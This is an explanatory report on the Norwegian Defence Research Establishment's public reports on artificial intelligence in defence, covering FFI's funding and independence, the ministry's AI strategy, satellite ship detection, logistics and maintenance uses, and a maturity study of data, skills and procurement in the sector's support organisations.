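# Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) reports on artificial intelligence in defence

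## FFI and its reports on artificial intelligence

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is the research institute of Norway's defence sector. The sector consists of the Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) and the bodies under it, including the Armed Forces and the Materiel Agency, which plans, buys and manages military equipment. FFI was founded in 1946 and has sites at Kjeller, near Oslo, and in Horten. It had 903 employees at the end of 2025, nearly all of them civilians, according to its annual report for that year. Its research ranges from missiles and underwater navigation to defence economics and security policy.

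FFI answers to the ministry, which sets its goals in a yearly allocation letter and appoints its board, though the employees elect two of the seven members. Its standing instructions require it to do research and development that the sector can use, and to give the political and military leadership timely, independent, research-based advice.

FFI gets most of its money from the Ministry of Defence and the defence sector, which also receive its advice. Its operating income in 2025 was 2.17 billion kroner, of which only 13.9 per cent was direct grants. Nearly half was payment from the defence sector for projects and assignments, and most of the rest came from other ministry funds. The annual report contains two different figures for the share from civilian and government customers, 10.3 and 21.1 per cent, so the breakdown is rough, but on either figure the ministry and its sector provided at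 least three quarters of the income. Income was also unusually high that year because of support for Ukraine, and most of the additional money went to things other than research.

The client stays involved in a project after paying for it. Each research project has a project council that follows the work and, at the end, assesses in writing whether the results were relevant, useful and on time. New projects need approval from a forum where the ministry, the Armed Forces, the sector's agencies and FFI are represented.

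About 80 per cent of FFI's activity is classified in some way, as are about 70 per cent of its reports and external notes. FFI produced 176 reports and 86 notes in 2025, so about 80 of these documents were open, across all subjects. The classified ones go mainly to the clients. The public reports on AI are therefore not a representative sample of what FFI knows, because findings about a weakness in a weapon system or a use of AI in intelligence work are the kind that would stay classified.

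### The Defence Analysis

FFI's best-known advisory product is the Defence Analysis (Forsvarsanalysen), a yearly report on how the Armed Forces should develop. Skjelland, Glærum and colleagues (2025) write in *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* that the report is meant to give the defence leadership a better grasp of that development. They judge the Armed Forces by the balance between the tasks politicians have set, the structure (people, equipment, organisation, buildings) and the money. They normally look 20 years ahead. The 2025 edition is the fourth, and the first to address the new long-term plan for 2025–2036, which parliament adopted in 2024.

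The report comes in an unclassified and a classified version. Skjelland and colleagues concede that it is hard to set out assumptions and results precisely without discussing classified matters. They therefore cite classified studies in the unclassified version, up to the level "confidential", and omit the authors' names for studies at that level. Readers without clearance can see that evidence exists but cannot check it.

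The Chief of Defence chaired the project council for the first four editions. The council also included the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the ministry's head of defence policy and long-term planning, and one of FFI's research directors. The ministry was the client for that project, which ended as planned in December 2024. A similar project continues the work with the Defence Staff as client, which is closer than the ministry to the organisation under review.

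Despite this, Skjelland and colleagues describe the analysis as critical and independent, and say it can be called a "red team" in defence planning. The term comes from the American defence sector of the 1960s, where such teams played the enemy in war games so that planners would not underrate an opponent with its own ideas. It now covers any group whose job is to challenge a plan's assumptions. FFI looks for assumptions that are failing, problems and opportunities that planners have missed or underrated, and imbalances between tasks, structure and money. Skjelland and colleagues add that the analysis is more than a red team, since FFI also does work that the planners need in any case, such as writing scenarios and calculating costs.

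Because FFI helps to build the basis for planning, it is well placed to see where that basis is weak, and it has access that no university would get. But it is also partly assessing its own work. FFI's researchers try to address this with workshops, most recently in December 2024, in which they look for critical assumptions in FFI's own analyses as well as in the plan. The latest round mostly confirmed the findings of earlier ones. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis has blind spots.

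The 2025 edition suggests that FFI has some independence in practice, because it criticises a plan that FFI's client has to carry out. Writing under their own names, Skjelland and colleagues say that the plan's greatest weakness is that everything in it has priority, that the money will not cover all the measures by 2036 on FFI's cost assumptions, and that the sector is too slow at buying equipment. The criticism about money is weaker evidence of independence, since a Chief of Defence can accept being told that the budget is too small.

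FFI's advice is harder to assess when its own interests are at stake, as they are with AI. The same edition advises the sector to consider how it will secure deep and up-to-date expertise in AI, and adds that most of the expertise, experience and contacts in military AI are at FFI. This may well be right, but FFI is also telling its main customers how much they need it, so a second opinion is desirable. There is some outside scrutiny. In 2025 a Swedish-led committee evaluated the department for strategic analyses, whose director sat on the council. According to FFI, the committee rated research quality and relevance "very good" and made 23 recommendations. However, an evaluation of a whole department does not check a particular piece of advice.

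### The ministry's AI strategy

Most of the later reports relate to the Norwegian Ministry of Defence's (Forsvarsdepartementet) *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren* (Strategy for artificial intelligence for the defence sector), from June 2023. The ministry notes that no authoritative definition of AI exists, and defines it as machines' ability to perform tasks that traditionally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns, learning from experience, drawing conclusions, predicting outcomes and taking action. The definition covers purely digital systems as well as the software behind autonomous vehicles and other physical machines.

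FFI's researchers use nearly the same wording. In *Modenhet for kunstig intelligens i forsvarssektorens støttevirksomhet* (Artificial intelligence in the Norwegian defence sector – maturity assessment of its support functions), Waage and Hemnes (2024) point out that what counts as AI changes over time. Hardly anyone today, for example, would call an automatic door intelligent. They also stress that AI is a general-purpose technology that can improve many existing systems and processes, rather than a single system the sector can buy.

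The distinction between specialised and general AI is easy to confuse with the one between specialised models and foundation models. Forsvarsdepartementet defines specialised AI as handling one task or a limited set of tasks, and general AI as able to handle any task that has traditionally required human intellect. The ministry wrote in 2023 that no general AI existed. Specialised models and foundation models differ in how developers build them and for what purpose. A specialised model does one narrow job, such as finding ships in satellite images. Developers train a foundation model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, on very large amounts of data so that it can serve many uses. A foundation model does not have to match people at everything, so it has no obvious place in the ministry's older pair of terms. A defence organisation can hope to train a ship detector on its own data,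 but it will usually depend on others for a large language model.

The ministry picked five focus areas, either because the sector has particular needs or strengths there or because it can introduce AI fairly quickly:

- Situational awareness and decision support. Norway has very large land and sea areas to watch with few people, and more sensor data than analysts can go through by hand.
- Defence against digital threats, where AI could help to detect, track and counter attacks on networks.
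- Logistics, including the reception of allied reinforcements. Civilian companies already have systems that the sector might take over.
- Weapon systems, both to improve Norway's own and to meet an opponent's autonomous ones.
- Support functions, meaning work such as maintenance, procurement, recruitment and accounting that sustains operations without being part of them.

For all of these, Forsvarsdepartementet commits the sector to five principles of responsible use, which it adapted from NATO's principles and extended with Norway's civilian AI strategy in mind:

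- Lawfulness: the sector develops and uses AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: a human being is clearly responsible, and it is settled who may decide on use.
- Explainability and traceability: people can understand and audit the application to a sufficient degree.
- Reliability and security: each application has an explicit, well-defined use, and the sector tests it for that use throughout its life and protects it against digital threats.
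- Governance: the system allows suitable interaction with people, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can take the necessary steps when it behaves in unintended ways. Operators get enough training to recognise abnormal behaviour.

What the principles require depends on how words like "sufficient" and "suitable" are interpreted. Forsvarsdepartementet calls meaningful human control very important, but it also holds that the right degree of control depends on the system's design, its purpose and the situation, and that some systems will have no operator. The principles therefore set no minimum level of human control. Weapons are subject to a firmer rule that predates the strategy. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Norway to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon it develops or acquires, and the ministry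 confirms that this applies to weapons that use AI.

Forsvarsdepartementet admits in the strategy's closing chapter that parts of the strategy have no resources or funding so far and will have to compete with other priorities in the ordinary budget rounds. The chapter lists many ambitions, including a data policy for the whole sector, a general improvement in skills, and an investment strategy with clear goals for AI.

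### FFI's current tasks on AI

FFI describes its AI specialists as central to following up the strategy, through advice on introducing AI responsibly and through NATO's work on principles for military AI. It has built the strategy into its ethics programme and linked it to the ministry's directive on new weapons. The largest new commitment in the 2025 annual report is the Norwegian Centre for Embodied AI. The university NTNU leads the centre, which is part of a government research programme known as the "AI billion". Embodied AI means autonomous systems that sense, decide and act physically. FFI will run one of the centre's three research competitions, on robots that search for targets on land and in water without GPS, and will hire two doctoral students.

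Forsvarsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt 2026* (2025), the allocation letter for that year, names AI in only one requirement. Twice a year, FFI must give a qualitative assessment of its own ability to use AI in support of the sector's goals. This requirement concerns FFI as a user of AI, not as a researcher or adviser. The research comes under three broad goals, which are to get research-based knowledge into decisions and plans, to speed up the adoption of technology, and to improve the pace and quality of investments. FFI must also manage its data so that others can reuse them when that is relevant and secure.

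In the same letter, Forsvarsdepartementet gives FFI 245.3 million kroner in core funding for 2026 but wants it to earn a larger share of its income in open competition. The ministry also wants more research suppliers to take part in classified work. It makes FFI responsible for advising on how to include them, so FFI has to help design the competition it will face. If the policy works, the defence sector could get the independent second opinion on AI that it has mostly lacked.

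### The public reports and what they can show

Forsvarsdepartementet dates FFI's strategic effort on AI to 2019. Among the main public reports since then are these:

- 2020, 2022 and 2023: studies by Fauske, one of them with Strand, of what digitalisation and automation will do to the sector's need for staff and skills.
- 2022: a study by Waage that explains AI and its limits and draws on research literature and other accounts of how civilian organisations use it.
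- 2022 to 2025: the Defence Analysis, once a year. The authors pull together FFI's research and use trend analyses, scenarios, cost calculations, simulation models and war games.
- 2024: companion studies by Garred and colleagues on the Logistics Organisation, which supplies the Armed Forces, and by Hemnes and Thingsaker on the Materiel Agency. Both go through possible uses of AI and weigh the potential against the obstacles.
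- 2024: the maturity study by Waage and Hemnes, based on interviews and documents.
- 2026: FFI's annual report for 2025, a self-report that includes user feedback from a small trial of an AI assistant.

FFI's work on AI provides three kinds of evidence, each suited to different questions. Strategic analyses and literature reviews help identify uses of AI to investigate. They can link a possible use to a military need, a cost and a plan, and draw on experience from other countries and from business. They cannot establish that a given system will work in Norwegian service. A review is also only as reliable as the studies it covers, many of which come from civilian companies with better data and less secrecy than the armed forces.

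Interviews and surveys provide information about the organisation that would have to use the technology. Waage and Hemnes interviewed people in the Logistics Organisation, the Materiel Agency, the Cyber Defence and the Defence Staff, and compared their answers with central documents. Such a study can reveal obstacles that no technical test would, for instance that two agencies each depend on data the other enters. The answers reflect the interviewees' views at the time, and the study does not measure how much AI would save. Studies of this type commonly score each dimension of maturity, but Waage and Hemnes chose not to, because researchers have not yet established which factors matter most or where one level of maturity ends and the next begins.

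Technical studies and trials come closest to showing whether something works, at least under the test conditions. They range from laboratory work to field experiments such as LandX, a yearly event at Rena where research groups try out new solutions for the Army and its allies. How much they show depends on what the researchers measure. In the trial from the annual report, FFI gave 32 employees a licensed version of Microsoft's assistant Copilot; 90 per cent reported that they saved time and 85 per cent that their texts improved. These results are survey evidence of users' impressions, and FFI reported no comparison group or timed tasks. A successful trial also does not mean that anyone will adopt the system. FFI's clients say that in several fields the users lack the skills or the money to turn its results into operational capability.

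## Where strategic analyses and literature reviews see uses for AI

The two latest public editions of the Defence Analysis (*Forsvarsanalysen*) each have a chapter on AI, covering support functions in 2024 and the Armed Forces as a whole in 2025. FFI had surveyed the technology earlier, for instance in a 2020 report on technology trends by Andås. *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* (Skjelland, Glærum and colleagues, 2024) cites that report when it describes AI as covering sensing, learning, understanding, reasoning, planning and action.

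FFI was already working on a 2026 edition when the 2025 edition came out, but it does not appear to have published one openly by early December 2026. The topics Skjelland and colleagues announced for it include personnel, logistics, communications and the new Finnish defence plan, but not AI.

### The argument for deep expertise

The 2025 chapter begins with how the Armed Forces already use AI. A few units have long used it in operations to analyse more data than people could go through by hand. Their systems detect and classify objects or signals, or find changes between two recordings. The Armed Forces are also starting to use AI to translate, search for information and produce text.

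Skjelland and colleagues also describe efforts in other countries. The United States has a chief digital and AI officer, whose organisation helps the armed forces introduce AI, and Britain and Russia have set up similar bodies. American defence projects on AI have a budget of 4.3 billion dollars, and one estimate put China's spending at 1.6 billion or more in 2021. These figures come from different years and kinds of sources, so they are a poor guide to who is ahead. They show only that governments expect AI to matter. Defence planners still have to take that seriously, because they need to understand technology an opponent may use, even if Norway's own AI systems disappoint.

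The chapter's most important claim is about uncertainty. Many experts say where they think AI is going, but Skjelland and colleagues hold that in practice nobody can know the state of the field even three or four years ahead. Some support for this caution comes from a forecasting tournament at FFI, mentioned in the 2024 edition, in which even the experts struggled to beat random guessing and were too confident in their own accuracy. Skjelland and colleagues cite the tournament as a warning about defence planning in general, not about AI.

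If they are right, AI is difficult for planners who normally look 20 years ahead. Skjelland and colleagues conclude that the Armed Forces need access to basic technical expertise in AI, so that they can choose among possible uses as these appear and recognise tasks that AI does not suit. They do not predict which uses will succeed. They therefore advise securing AI expertise, but give no cost or deadline. The advice is almost impossible to refute, because expertise is useful however the technology develops, and it does not specify how much expertise the sector needs or which organisation should have it.

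A later development fits the claim about uncertainty. The 2025 chapter does not mention writing software, but in November 2026 Trygve Sparr, the FFI research director responsible for the institute's AI effort, said that AI had transformed software development and become indispensable to it, including in the Armed Forces.

The chapter names three areas where AI will matter greatly: intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance; cyber security and cyber operations; and logistics and other support functions. Skjelland and colleagues say that these largely reflect the five focus areas in the ministry's strategy. The main omission is weapon systems, which the ministry lists separately and which critics worry about most. Another chapter of the 2025 edition, on autonomy and swarms, covers part of that subject, and FFI may cover the rest in classified work.

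### Finding ships in satellite images

Norway has had its own satellites for maritime surveillance since 2010. They pick up AIS, the identification signals that ships broadcast by radio. A crew can switch off the transmitter to stay hidden, so surveillance also needs radar images, which show vessels in darkness and through cloud whether or not they broadcast. Someone then has to search each image for possible ships and tell them apart from waves, ice and small islands. A vessel that appears on radar without a matching AIS signal deserves a closer look.

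This is a typical job for a specialised model. Sparr called it a great step forward when FFI could hand the analysis over to AI. He told an FFI breakfast meeting in Oslo that people could analyse about two sets of satellite data a day by hand, but with AI they could go through hundreds of images within minutes (Rognsvåg, *FFI bruker KI, men anser dem som innsidetrusler*, 2026).

This is the only before-and-after comparison of its kind for a use of AI in FFI's strategic writing, but it is a speaker's rough figure rather than a published measurement. Sparr did not say how many analysts did the manual work or how large the images were, though the difference is so big that these details would hardly change the conclusion about speed. The comparison does not measure accuracy. If a fast detector misses small boats or reports ice as ships, a person has to check its results later. Judging the gain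 for surveillance would require the share of real ships that each method finds and the number of false detections per image.

The supply of images is likely to grow. Norway is preparing to launch its first radar satellite optimised for maritime use, according to *Beyond AIS* (Cazalet, 2026). The Norwegian Space Centre leads the programme behind it, in coordination with the Armed Forces and the Coastal Administration. In 2024 Skjelland and colleagues expected the launch in 2025 or 2026. They argued that the programme would give the Armed Forces considerably more operational effect than Norway's other space efforts, at a lower cost. Their argument depends on someone being able to interpret the images quickly, although they do not mention AI in making it.

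Skjelland and colleagues see easy gains in extending the method to similar data from other existing and future platforms. They also expect AI to be important for uncrewed vehicles in places with poor communications, where a vehicle cannot send all its data back for analysis and has to interpret its surroundings on board. They mention that AI could go through text, sound, pictures and video from open sources. They do not estimate the gain from any of these uses.

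### Cyber security and the objection from NUPI

The 2025 chapter's discussion of cyber security is short and optimistic. As the defence sector digitises, it depends more on its computer systems and has more to lose from an attack on them. Skjelland and colleagues write that AI has proved very promising for detecting and understanding digital threats, that the amount of information makes AI necessary, and that it has also shown potential for responding to attacks. They cite no study for this. In the 2024 edition, Skjelland and colleagues had also pointed out that AI gives attackers new opportunities.

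Claudia Emilie Aanonsen, a senior researcher at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), is much more sceptical. She studied Norway's warning system for digital infrastructure, VDI, which consists of network sensors that the state places with critical companies and organisations. In 2023 the National Security Authority handed over a new version costing up to 500 million kroner to the Armed Forces, according to Forskning.no's *Derfor gir ikke KI og automatisering bedre sikkerhet* (2026), a July article that NUPI produced and paid for.

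Sensors of this kind mainly look for known threats, such as repeated wrong passwords or particular web searches. Increasingly, such systems also use machine learning to look for anomalies, meaning activity that is unusual for the network. In principle, this lets them catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But the analysts Aanonsen interviewed receive many alerts, most of them false, and sort them with the help of experience and what one analyst called gut feeling. In NUPI's *Why AI and Automation Do Not Equal Better Security*, she says that when a system flags anything unusual, "almost anything becomes suspicious".

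False alarms are a problem largely because attacks are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a network has a million events a day and ten of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags one per cent of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms, so an analyst who opens an alert has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding part of an attack. Better models reduce the number of false alarms, but even a low error rate leaves analysts with many to sort through.

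Aanonsen also argues that what counts as a threat depends on choices by engineers, analysts, policymakers and companies. Her article *Operationalising uncertainty*, in the journal *Security Dialogue*, draws on interviews with technical operators, engineers and institutional actors. She concludes that anomaly detection creates new uncertainty and new interpretive work, and does not deliver the seamless overview its promoters often promise.

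Aanonsen's argument concerns intrusion detection, not military AI in general, and she does not discuss FFI, but it bears directly on one of FFI's three areas. Skjelland and colleagues treat the mass of information as a problem that AI relieves, while Aanonsen finds that the sensors add to it. Both can be true. Her interviews do not show that networks with machine learning are less secure than networks without it, so the headline about security goes further than her evidence. No public measurements support FFI's optimism either. Comparing attacks found, attacks missed and analyst hours with and without machine learning would provide better evidence than either text does.

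### Uses in logistics and procurement

For logistics, the 2025 edition refers readers to the 2024 chapter. Skjelland and colleagues focused on support functions in that chapter because AI is easier to introduce in them. A model in a combat system has to work in confusing surroundings, under strict legal and ethical demands, and against an opponent who wants it to fail. AI in a warehouse or procurement office faces fewer of these problems, and civilian companies have already tried many of the relevant uses. Support functions are also large, taking up about 11,800 full-time equivalents in 2018, around 60 per cent of the sector's total.

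The chapter covers uses where the technology is fairly mature and companies or armed forces have begun to explore it. The 2024 companion studies on the Logistics Organisation and the Materiel Agency cover these uses in more detail.

| Area | Proposed uses | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Investment projects | Predict delays, sort unstructured data such as maintenance logs, summarise decision documents | Better control of the project portfolio |
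| Maintenance | Predict when equipment and buildings need work, find faults | Smaller and cheaper repairs |
| Planning and purchasing | Estimate future needs, place orders under framework agreements, predict late deliveries | Parts and supplies available at the right time |
| Warehousing | Robots and driverless vehicles, stock monitoring, better use of space | Less need for land and buildings |

Planners could estimate peacetime needs from past consumption. For crisis and war, where there is little consumption data, Skjelland and colleagues suggest training models on data from war games and simulations. But a model trained this way will reproduce whatever the game's designers assumed about how fast an army uses up ammunition and spare parts.

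Predictive maintenance schedules work using data on actual use and wear, whereas a calendar-based plan sends a vehicle to the workshop after a fixed number of months, whatever its condition. The system needs this data for each vehicle or aircraft, along with records of what failed and when, all in a comparable form. A model learns from the records which patterns tend to precede a fault, and the system alerts the workshop when a similar pattern appears. The workshop can then make a small, fairly cheap repair before serious damage occurs.

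The main difficulty is getting usable records. The air division of the Materiel Agency and FFI have started a pilot project in which AI sorts aircraft fault messages by numerical code. This turns old messages into data that a future predictive model could use. Skjelland and colleagues say that the sorting makes better maintenance possible but give no results from the pilot. To go further, the Armed Forces would need a system for producing and organising the data.

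Even good peacetime data may not be representative of a crisis or a war, a problem civilian companies seldom face. Aircraft that fly much more, from worse runways and with less time between missions, will probably wear differently, so the predictions could get worse when the Armed Forces depend on them most. An opponent also has reason to tamper with the data, to make the system fail or to make its users distrust it.

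The gains in the table, including the one from predictive maintenance, are therefore expected, not measured. Skjelland and colleagues give no figure for money or hours saved in the Norwegian defence sector. Measuring the gain from predictive maintenance would require comparing repair costs and days out of service between equipment on a predictive plan and similar equipment serviced at calendar intervals, and counting the faults that the model missed.

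They are cautious about staff savings. They thought the AI of late 2023 could save time on particular tasks but not take over whole positions, and they cite experience from elsewhere that organisations did best when they used AI to strengthen people's work rather than to replace people. Small savings could still add up, since one per cent of 11,800 full-time equivalents is 118, but an hour saved here and there does not free anyone for operational duty unless managers reorganise the work.

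The chapter draws here on Waage's 2022 literature review, which found that the largest gains are qualitative. Organisations use information faster, plan better and have more of their equipment available, which for the Armed Forces would mean better readiness and endurance. AI could also spare employees some heavy or dangerous work. These benefits matter more to a military force than a lower wage bill, but they are harder to measure, and much of the evidence comes from civilian organisations. Skjelland and colleagues call for realistic expectations of both the pace and the effect in the short term. They still recommend starting pilot projects, because organisations learn from limited use and become better prepared for wider use.

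### Regulation and the ethical debate

Skjelland and colleagues write in the 2025 chapter that some people regard military AI as controversial, citing the campaign Stop Killer Robots. They say such campaigns arguably take an extreme position, but that some military uses undoubtedly raise challenges. The defence sector has responded with the five principles in the ministry's strategy. The chapter discusses this in a section whose heading says that regulation of AI is falling into place.

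They do not explain what makes the position extreme. Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The treaty would ban weapons that target people or that no one can meaningfully control, and would require human control over the rest. The campaigners argue that a machine that selects a person as a target reduces that person to data, that it cannot understand what it means to kill, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when it kills unlawfully.

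The Ministry of Defence also values meaningful human control, but it disagrees with the campaign about whether international law should set a minimum. Both sides have serious arguments, and "extreme" is a poor description of the side that wants a treaty. A binding ban could restrict Norway against an opponent who ignores it. Without one, each state decides for itself how much control is enough, and the pressure to leave more to the machine will be greatest in a war.

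The heading on regulation is also stronger than the text below it, which mostly describes cooperation and voluntary commitments. A NATO board for data and AI works on practices and tools for following the principles, and Norway takes part with 15 other countries in an American-led partnership on AI in defence. About 60 countries had endorsed a February 2023 international political declaration on responsible military use of AI by early 2025, including every NATO member except Norway. Skjelland and colleagues don't explain the exception. The only process listed that could produce binding rules is in the United Nations, where states have discussed a possible protocol on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 without reaching a clear consensus.

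In a November 2026 op-ed in the newspaper Forsvarets forum, *KI i krig er allerede ille nok* (AI in war is already bad enough), Ali (2026) argued that the Norwegian public deserves a broad debate on the use of AI in war. FFI could contribute a good deal to that debate. Skjelland and colleagues list knowledge-based public debate among the purposes of the Defence Analysis, but their own chapter deals with the campaigners' objection in one sentence.

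## What interviews and surveys found about readiness, data and skills

The gains FFI expects from AI in logistics and procurement depend on whether the organisations involved can use it. Waage and Hemnes examined two of these organisations, the Logistics Organisation and the Materiel Agency, and concluded in March 2024 that their AI maturity was low. Both had problems with data and computers, but Waage and Hemnes thought the lack of plans, money and skills held them back more.

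### How the maturity study worked

The study is part of an FFI project on cost efficiency. Support functions are so large that even modest improvements would matter. Earlier efficiency programmes relied mostly on reorganisation, specialisation and economies of scale, and paid little attention to AI.

Waage and Hemnes built a framework from existing maturity models and from research on why AI projects succeed or fail. It has six dimensions with three indicators each. The indicators for data, for example, are quantity, quality and use. They considered ethics, law and security under all six dimensions, instead of separately as some frameworks do, because problems of these kinds arise within the dimensions. A privacy problem, for instance, comes from particular data.

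Between April and September 2022, FFI researchers held 22 interviews with 26 people, mostly from the two organisations under study. They started with key people, asked each whom to talk to next, and stopped when new interviews added little. This method is efficient, but people may recommend colleagues who share their views. The researchers did not record the interviews, but at least two of them attended nearly every one, and each took notes independently.

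Few interviewees had any experience with AI, so the researchers asked mainly about earlier digitalisation projects and inferred how AI projects would fare. This inference is reasonable for problems such as slow procurement or poor data, which would affect almost any software. It is weaker for knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, especially since the interviews ended about two months before ChatGPT was released.

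Waage and Hemnes rated the maturity of each dimension on a colour scale instead of giving numerical scores. The scale runs from maturity that promotes the use of AI to maturity that hinders it.

| Dimension | Main finding | Effect on the use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | Top managers support AI, but plans, targets and dedicated money are missing | Significant barrier |
| Organisation and processes | Many tasks suit AI, but expertise is scattered and coordination is weak | Room for improvement, but no significant barrier to starting |
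| Technology and infrastructure | A shared system holds most structured data, but computing power is short | Possible barrier, though small projects can start |
| Data | Large amounts, uneven quality, little use in decisions | Possible barrier, though small projects can start |
| Execution | Procurement is slow and experiments have no budget | Possible barrier, though small projects can start |
| Skills and culture | Few specialists, little basic knowledge, resistance to change | Significant barrier |

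### The state of the data

Both organisations have decades of data on transactions, stock, equipment and maintenance. The data cover many items, but often with few records for each. The Armed Forces manage several hundred thousand different articles, most of which are rarely issued. If a warehouse has issued a certain pump four times in ten years, a model has only four observations for predicting the next order, however large the whole database is. Waage and Hemnes suggest adapting civilian systems in such cases, or developing new ones with other countries.

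Many of the quality problems start when someone enters the data. Warehouse staff first register deliveries and stock counts on paper and type them into the computer system later. They lack barcode readers, and few sensors record anything automatically. Some employees find the system so awkward or unreliable that they keep their own records in Excel and transfer them later, typically at the end of the month. A model that uses the official system may therefore use figures that are weeks old. Some stored articles have no registered size or weight, which a model would need to make better use of warehouse space.

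One project moved equipment data from older systems into the shared one, and several interviewees now consider these data good. Usually, though, data quality is high just after such a clean-up and then falls, because there are no clear rules for how and how often people should enter new data. Suppliers also deliver incomplete data, partly because buyers lack experience in specifying what they need. Interviewees at the Materiel Agency added that good data could be expensive and that buyers sometimes prioritised the equipment's operational qualities. This may be sensible in a single purchase, but missing data can make maintenance harder to predict for years afterwards.

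Text is even less accessible. Hemnes and Thingsaker (2024), in *Anvendelse av kunstig intelligens i Forsvarsmateriell* (Application of artificial intelligence in the Norwegian Defence Materiel Agency), describe an archive that some employees regard as a place where documents are forgotten. The same investment project can appear under several differently written case numbers, and employees don't always follow the standard for naming documents, so people searching the archive can't know whether they have found everything.

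Even good data often go unused. Interviewees said that decisions were frequently based on gut feeling or informed guesses. People in the Logistics Organisation trusted the shared system less than people in the Materiel Agency did. Waage and Hemnes warn that employees who distrust the data will probably distrust an AI system trained on them.

These findings are based on what employees said about the data. The researchers did not check a sample of records for errors, though they recommend that later studies do so. The interviews cannot show what share of the records is wrong, or whether the Logistics Organisation's lower trust is justified.

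Fauske and Strand interviewed FFI's technology groups in 2022. The institute's AI experts called the systems for collecting, managing and sharing data a central challenge for the Armed Forces, partly because a single organisation may not be able to realise AI's potential alone. The experts know this problem from building AI systems, but they are also colleagues of the researchers who interviewed them.

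### Computing power and security

The sector has done much of the groundwork by reducing over a hundred administrative systems to a handful. Most were combined in one system built on the business software SAP, which both organisations use. Ammunition, IT equipment and the F-35 fighter still have separate systems. The ammunition system exchanges data with SAP directly, while the IT equipment system partly requires manual work.

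The ordinary IT platform is too weak for developing AI models. A civilian company would rent computing power from a cloud provider, but security rules limit how far the defence sector can do this. Waage and Hemnes describe how FFI and operational units of the Armed Forces work around the problem. A unit's complete data go to a separate network with powerful servers at FFI, because an unclassified extract would not be enough. Developers train the model there, then install it on the unit's own system and improve it as users report problems.

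The unit still needs its own servers, because running a model can take at least as much computing power as developing it. Getting the results to where people need them can also be difficult, and in some cases someone reads them off one computer and types them into another.

Waage and Hemnes think this approach can work for limited projects, but that wide use requires cloud technology across the sector. The MAST procurement programme is meant to provide it. Interviewees who knew the programme said it had no part devoted to AI. Waage and Hemnes wanted the sector to correct this at once, before units built many local systems that would be hard to connect later.

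Security came up in most interviews. One interviewee said the security regime "trips you up all the way". Others complained that security staff turned down proposals without good reasons and got involved too late. Waage and Hemnes recommend involving security staff from the start, as the Cyber Defence's digitalisation department has begun to do. The complaints seem to come mainly from people who were waiting for approval, and a security officer might describe the same cases differently. AI systems are open to tampering and their behaviour is hard to explain, so a careful assessment will sometimes take time.

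### Management, money and skills

The ministry's 2023 strategy set goals for the sector, but neither organisation had turned them into plans with targets and a baseline for measuring progress. Most of the managers interviewed had a basic idea of what AI is but didn't know much about what it can and cannot do. Enthusiasts did much of the digitalisation work on top of their ordinary jobs, and funding usually came one year at a time.

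Both organisations had begun to use software robots, a simpler technology than AI that carries out repetitive office tasks by following fixed rules. According to Waage and Hemnes, the robots had not produced the expected staff savings because managers had not followed up. This suggests that AI may also fall short of expectations if managers do not follow up.

Fauske's 2023 study of automation and skills similarly found that lower technological competence among leaders was associated with slower adoption of new technology. It is unclear which caused the other, because leaders in places that adopt little new technology also have fewer chances to learn about it.

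The defence sector's procurement process is poorly suited to AI. Its model for investment projects usually requires a detailed specification early on, followed by many checkpoints, but AI systems tend to need repeated trials with users before anyone knows what to specify. Buying through the operating budget can also be slow. One interviewee had seen off-the-shelf purchases take two to three years, long enough for the person who proposed the purchase to have changed jobs.

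Funding was also difficult because applicants had to show budget savings, while AI often saves a few minutes here and there or improves a decision. There was no dedicated budget for experiments. The sector had recently set up a central fund for restructuring, but the interviews mostly describe experience from before that.

Neither organisation had its own AI developers. They were supposed to use those of the Cyber Defence, which lacked the AI skills and capacity to serve others. FFI was the only group in the sector with strong AI development skills to offer other organisations, but it was too small for larger projects. Some units had hired recent graduates as programmers and trained them internally, with good results. Most employees with digital skills had taught themselves, often in their spare time. Interviewees also described a weak culture for innovation, fear of losing interesting tasks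 or jobs, and fatigue after years of reorganisation.

### The verdict and the proposed measures

Waage and Hemnes judged maturity to be low overall, but insist that this is no reason to wait. An organisation that postpones AI until it is ready, they argue, risks having the same problems in five or ten years. They propose twelve measures in four areas:

- Strategic governance: turn the ministry's AI strategy into concrete plans, including a five-year roadmap for each organisation; bring older digital strategies into line with it; and work on culture and attitudes, for instance by accepting a temporary fall in results while people learn.
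- Organisation and skills: set up a central AI unit for the sector; gather digital expertise in a small unit within each organisation; create arenas for sharing experience; and train managers and employees.
- Experimentation and innovation: create a budget for AI experiments where failure is acceptable; adapt procurement to technology that changes quickly; and draw up a portfolio of possible projects and start pilots.
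- Technical support and data: improve the collection and quality of data; and find out what AI requires from the MAST cloud programme.

Waage and Hemnes recommend starting with the plans, the revision of older strategies, the pilots and the cloud requirements. They say their data are not enough to decide how to organise the central AI unit, the local units or the new procurement model, and that these need further study. They give no timetable or cost estimate for the measures. They also note that simpler tools, such as software robots and standard reports, will sometimes work better than AI.

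The advice to start now is sensible, but the interviews provide little evidence for it because the two organisations had hardly any AI projects to discuss. The advice relies more on research from elsewhere and on operational units that began with imperfect infrastructure. Pilots can also do harm. Interviewees said failed initiatives put people off new ones, so the choice of first projects matters a great deal.

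### Eight recommendations for the Materiel Agency

The Materiel Agency faces a growing workload because parliament has decided to strengthen the Armed Forces considerably. Hemnes and Thingsaker searched research literature, reports and websites for mature, cheap uses of AI that the agency could develop in under a year without much outside coordination. They also talked to the agency to make sure that the needs they had found in earlier reports were still real. They recommend that it:

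1. turn the sector's AI strategy into concrete goals and plans
2. strengthen culture and attitudes that favour AI
3. centralise its digital expertise
4. improve knowledge of AI among managers and employees
5. draw up a portfolio of AI projects and start two or three pilots
6. adapt its procurement processes
7. improve the collection and quality of data
8. assess what technical infrastructure AI requires.

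Hemnes and Thingsaker acknowledge that the maturity study had already made these recommendations, apart from a few adaptations. Hemnes co-wrote both reports, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

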